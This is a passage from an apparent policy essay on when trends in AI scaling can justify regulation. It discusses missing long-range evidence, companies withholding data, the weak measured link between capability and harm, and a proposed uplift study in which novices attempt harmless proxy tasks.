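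Evidence of past forecast errors at long lead times is the hardest to get, because effort can't produce it any sooner. Sarma and colleagues point out that if human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is available. A government that thinks the harm could be catastrophic may then reasonably act on a trend that fails this test. It should say that it is acting because of the potential harm, so that nobody later treats the decision as proof that the forecast was reliable.

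A trend can also fail a test because a company keeps its data secret. If that failure counted against regulation, every company would have a reason to withhold data. A regulator could instead assume the worst plausible case about the missing data until the company lets an independent evaluator see them.

### Do they admit too much?

The opposite objection is that no tested mechanism links scale to harm. More compute lowers loss, and models with lower loss are often more capable, but nobody has measured how many more attacks or accidents follow from a given increase in capability. The number depends on who gets access, what else they need, and how well defenses work. A regulator could pass most of the tests using an accurately measured trend in something harmless.

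This is a good reason not to base a halt on a trend alone. It is a weaker objection to requiring an evaluation, which is one way to find out whether the danger exists. Some evidence of harm also exists already. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' security analyses indicate that malicious actors use AI in cyberattacks. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, and neither example shows how harm grows with scale.

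Researchers could test the link more directly by giving groups of novices access to models of different ability and asking them to attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. If success rose steadily with the models' scores on a capability index, regulators would have something like the dose-response curve they use for radiation. If it rose only for models with particular training, regulators should track the relevant skill for that danger instead of the general index.
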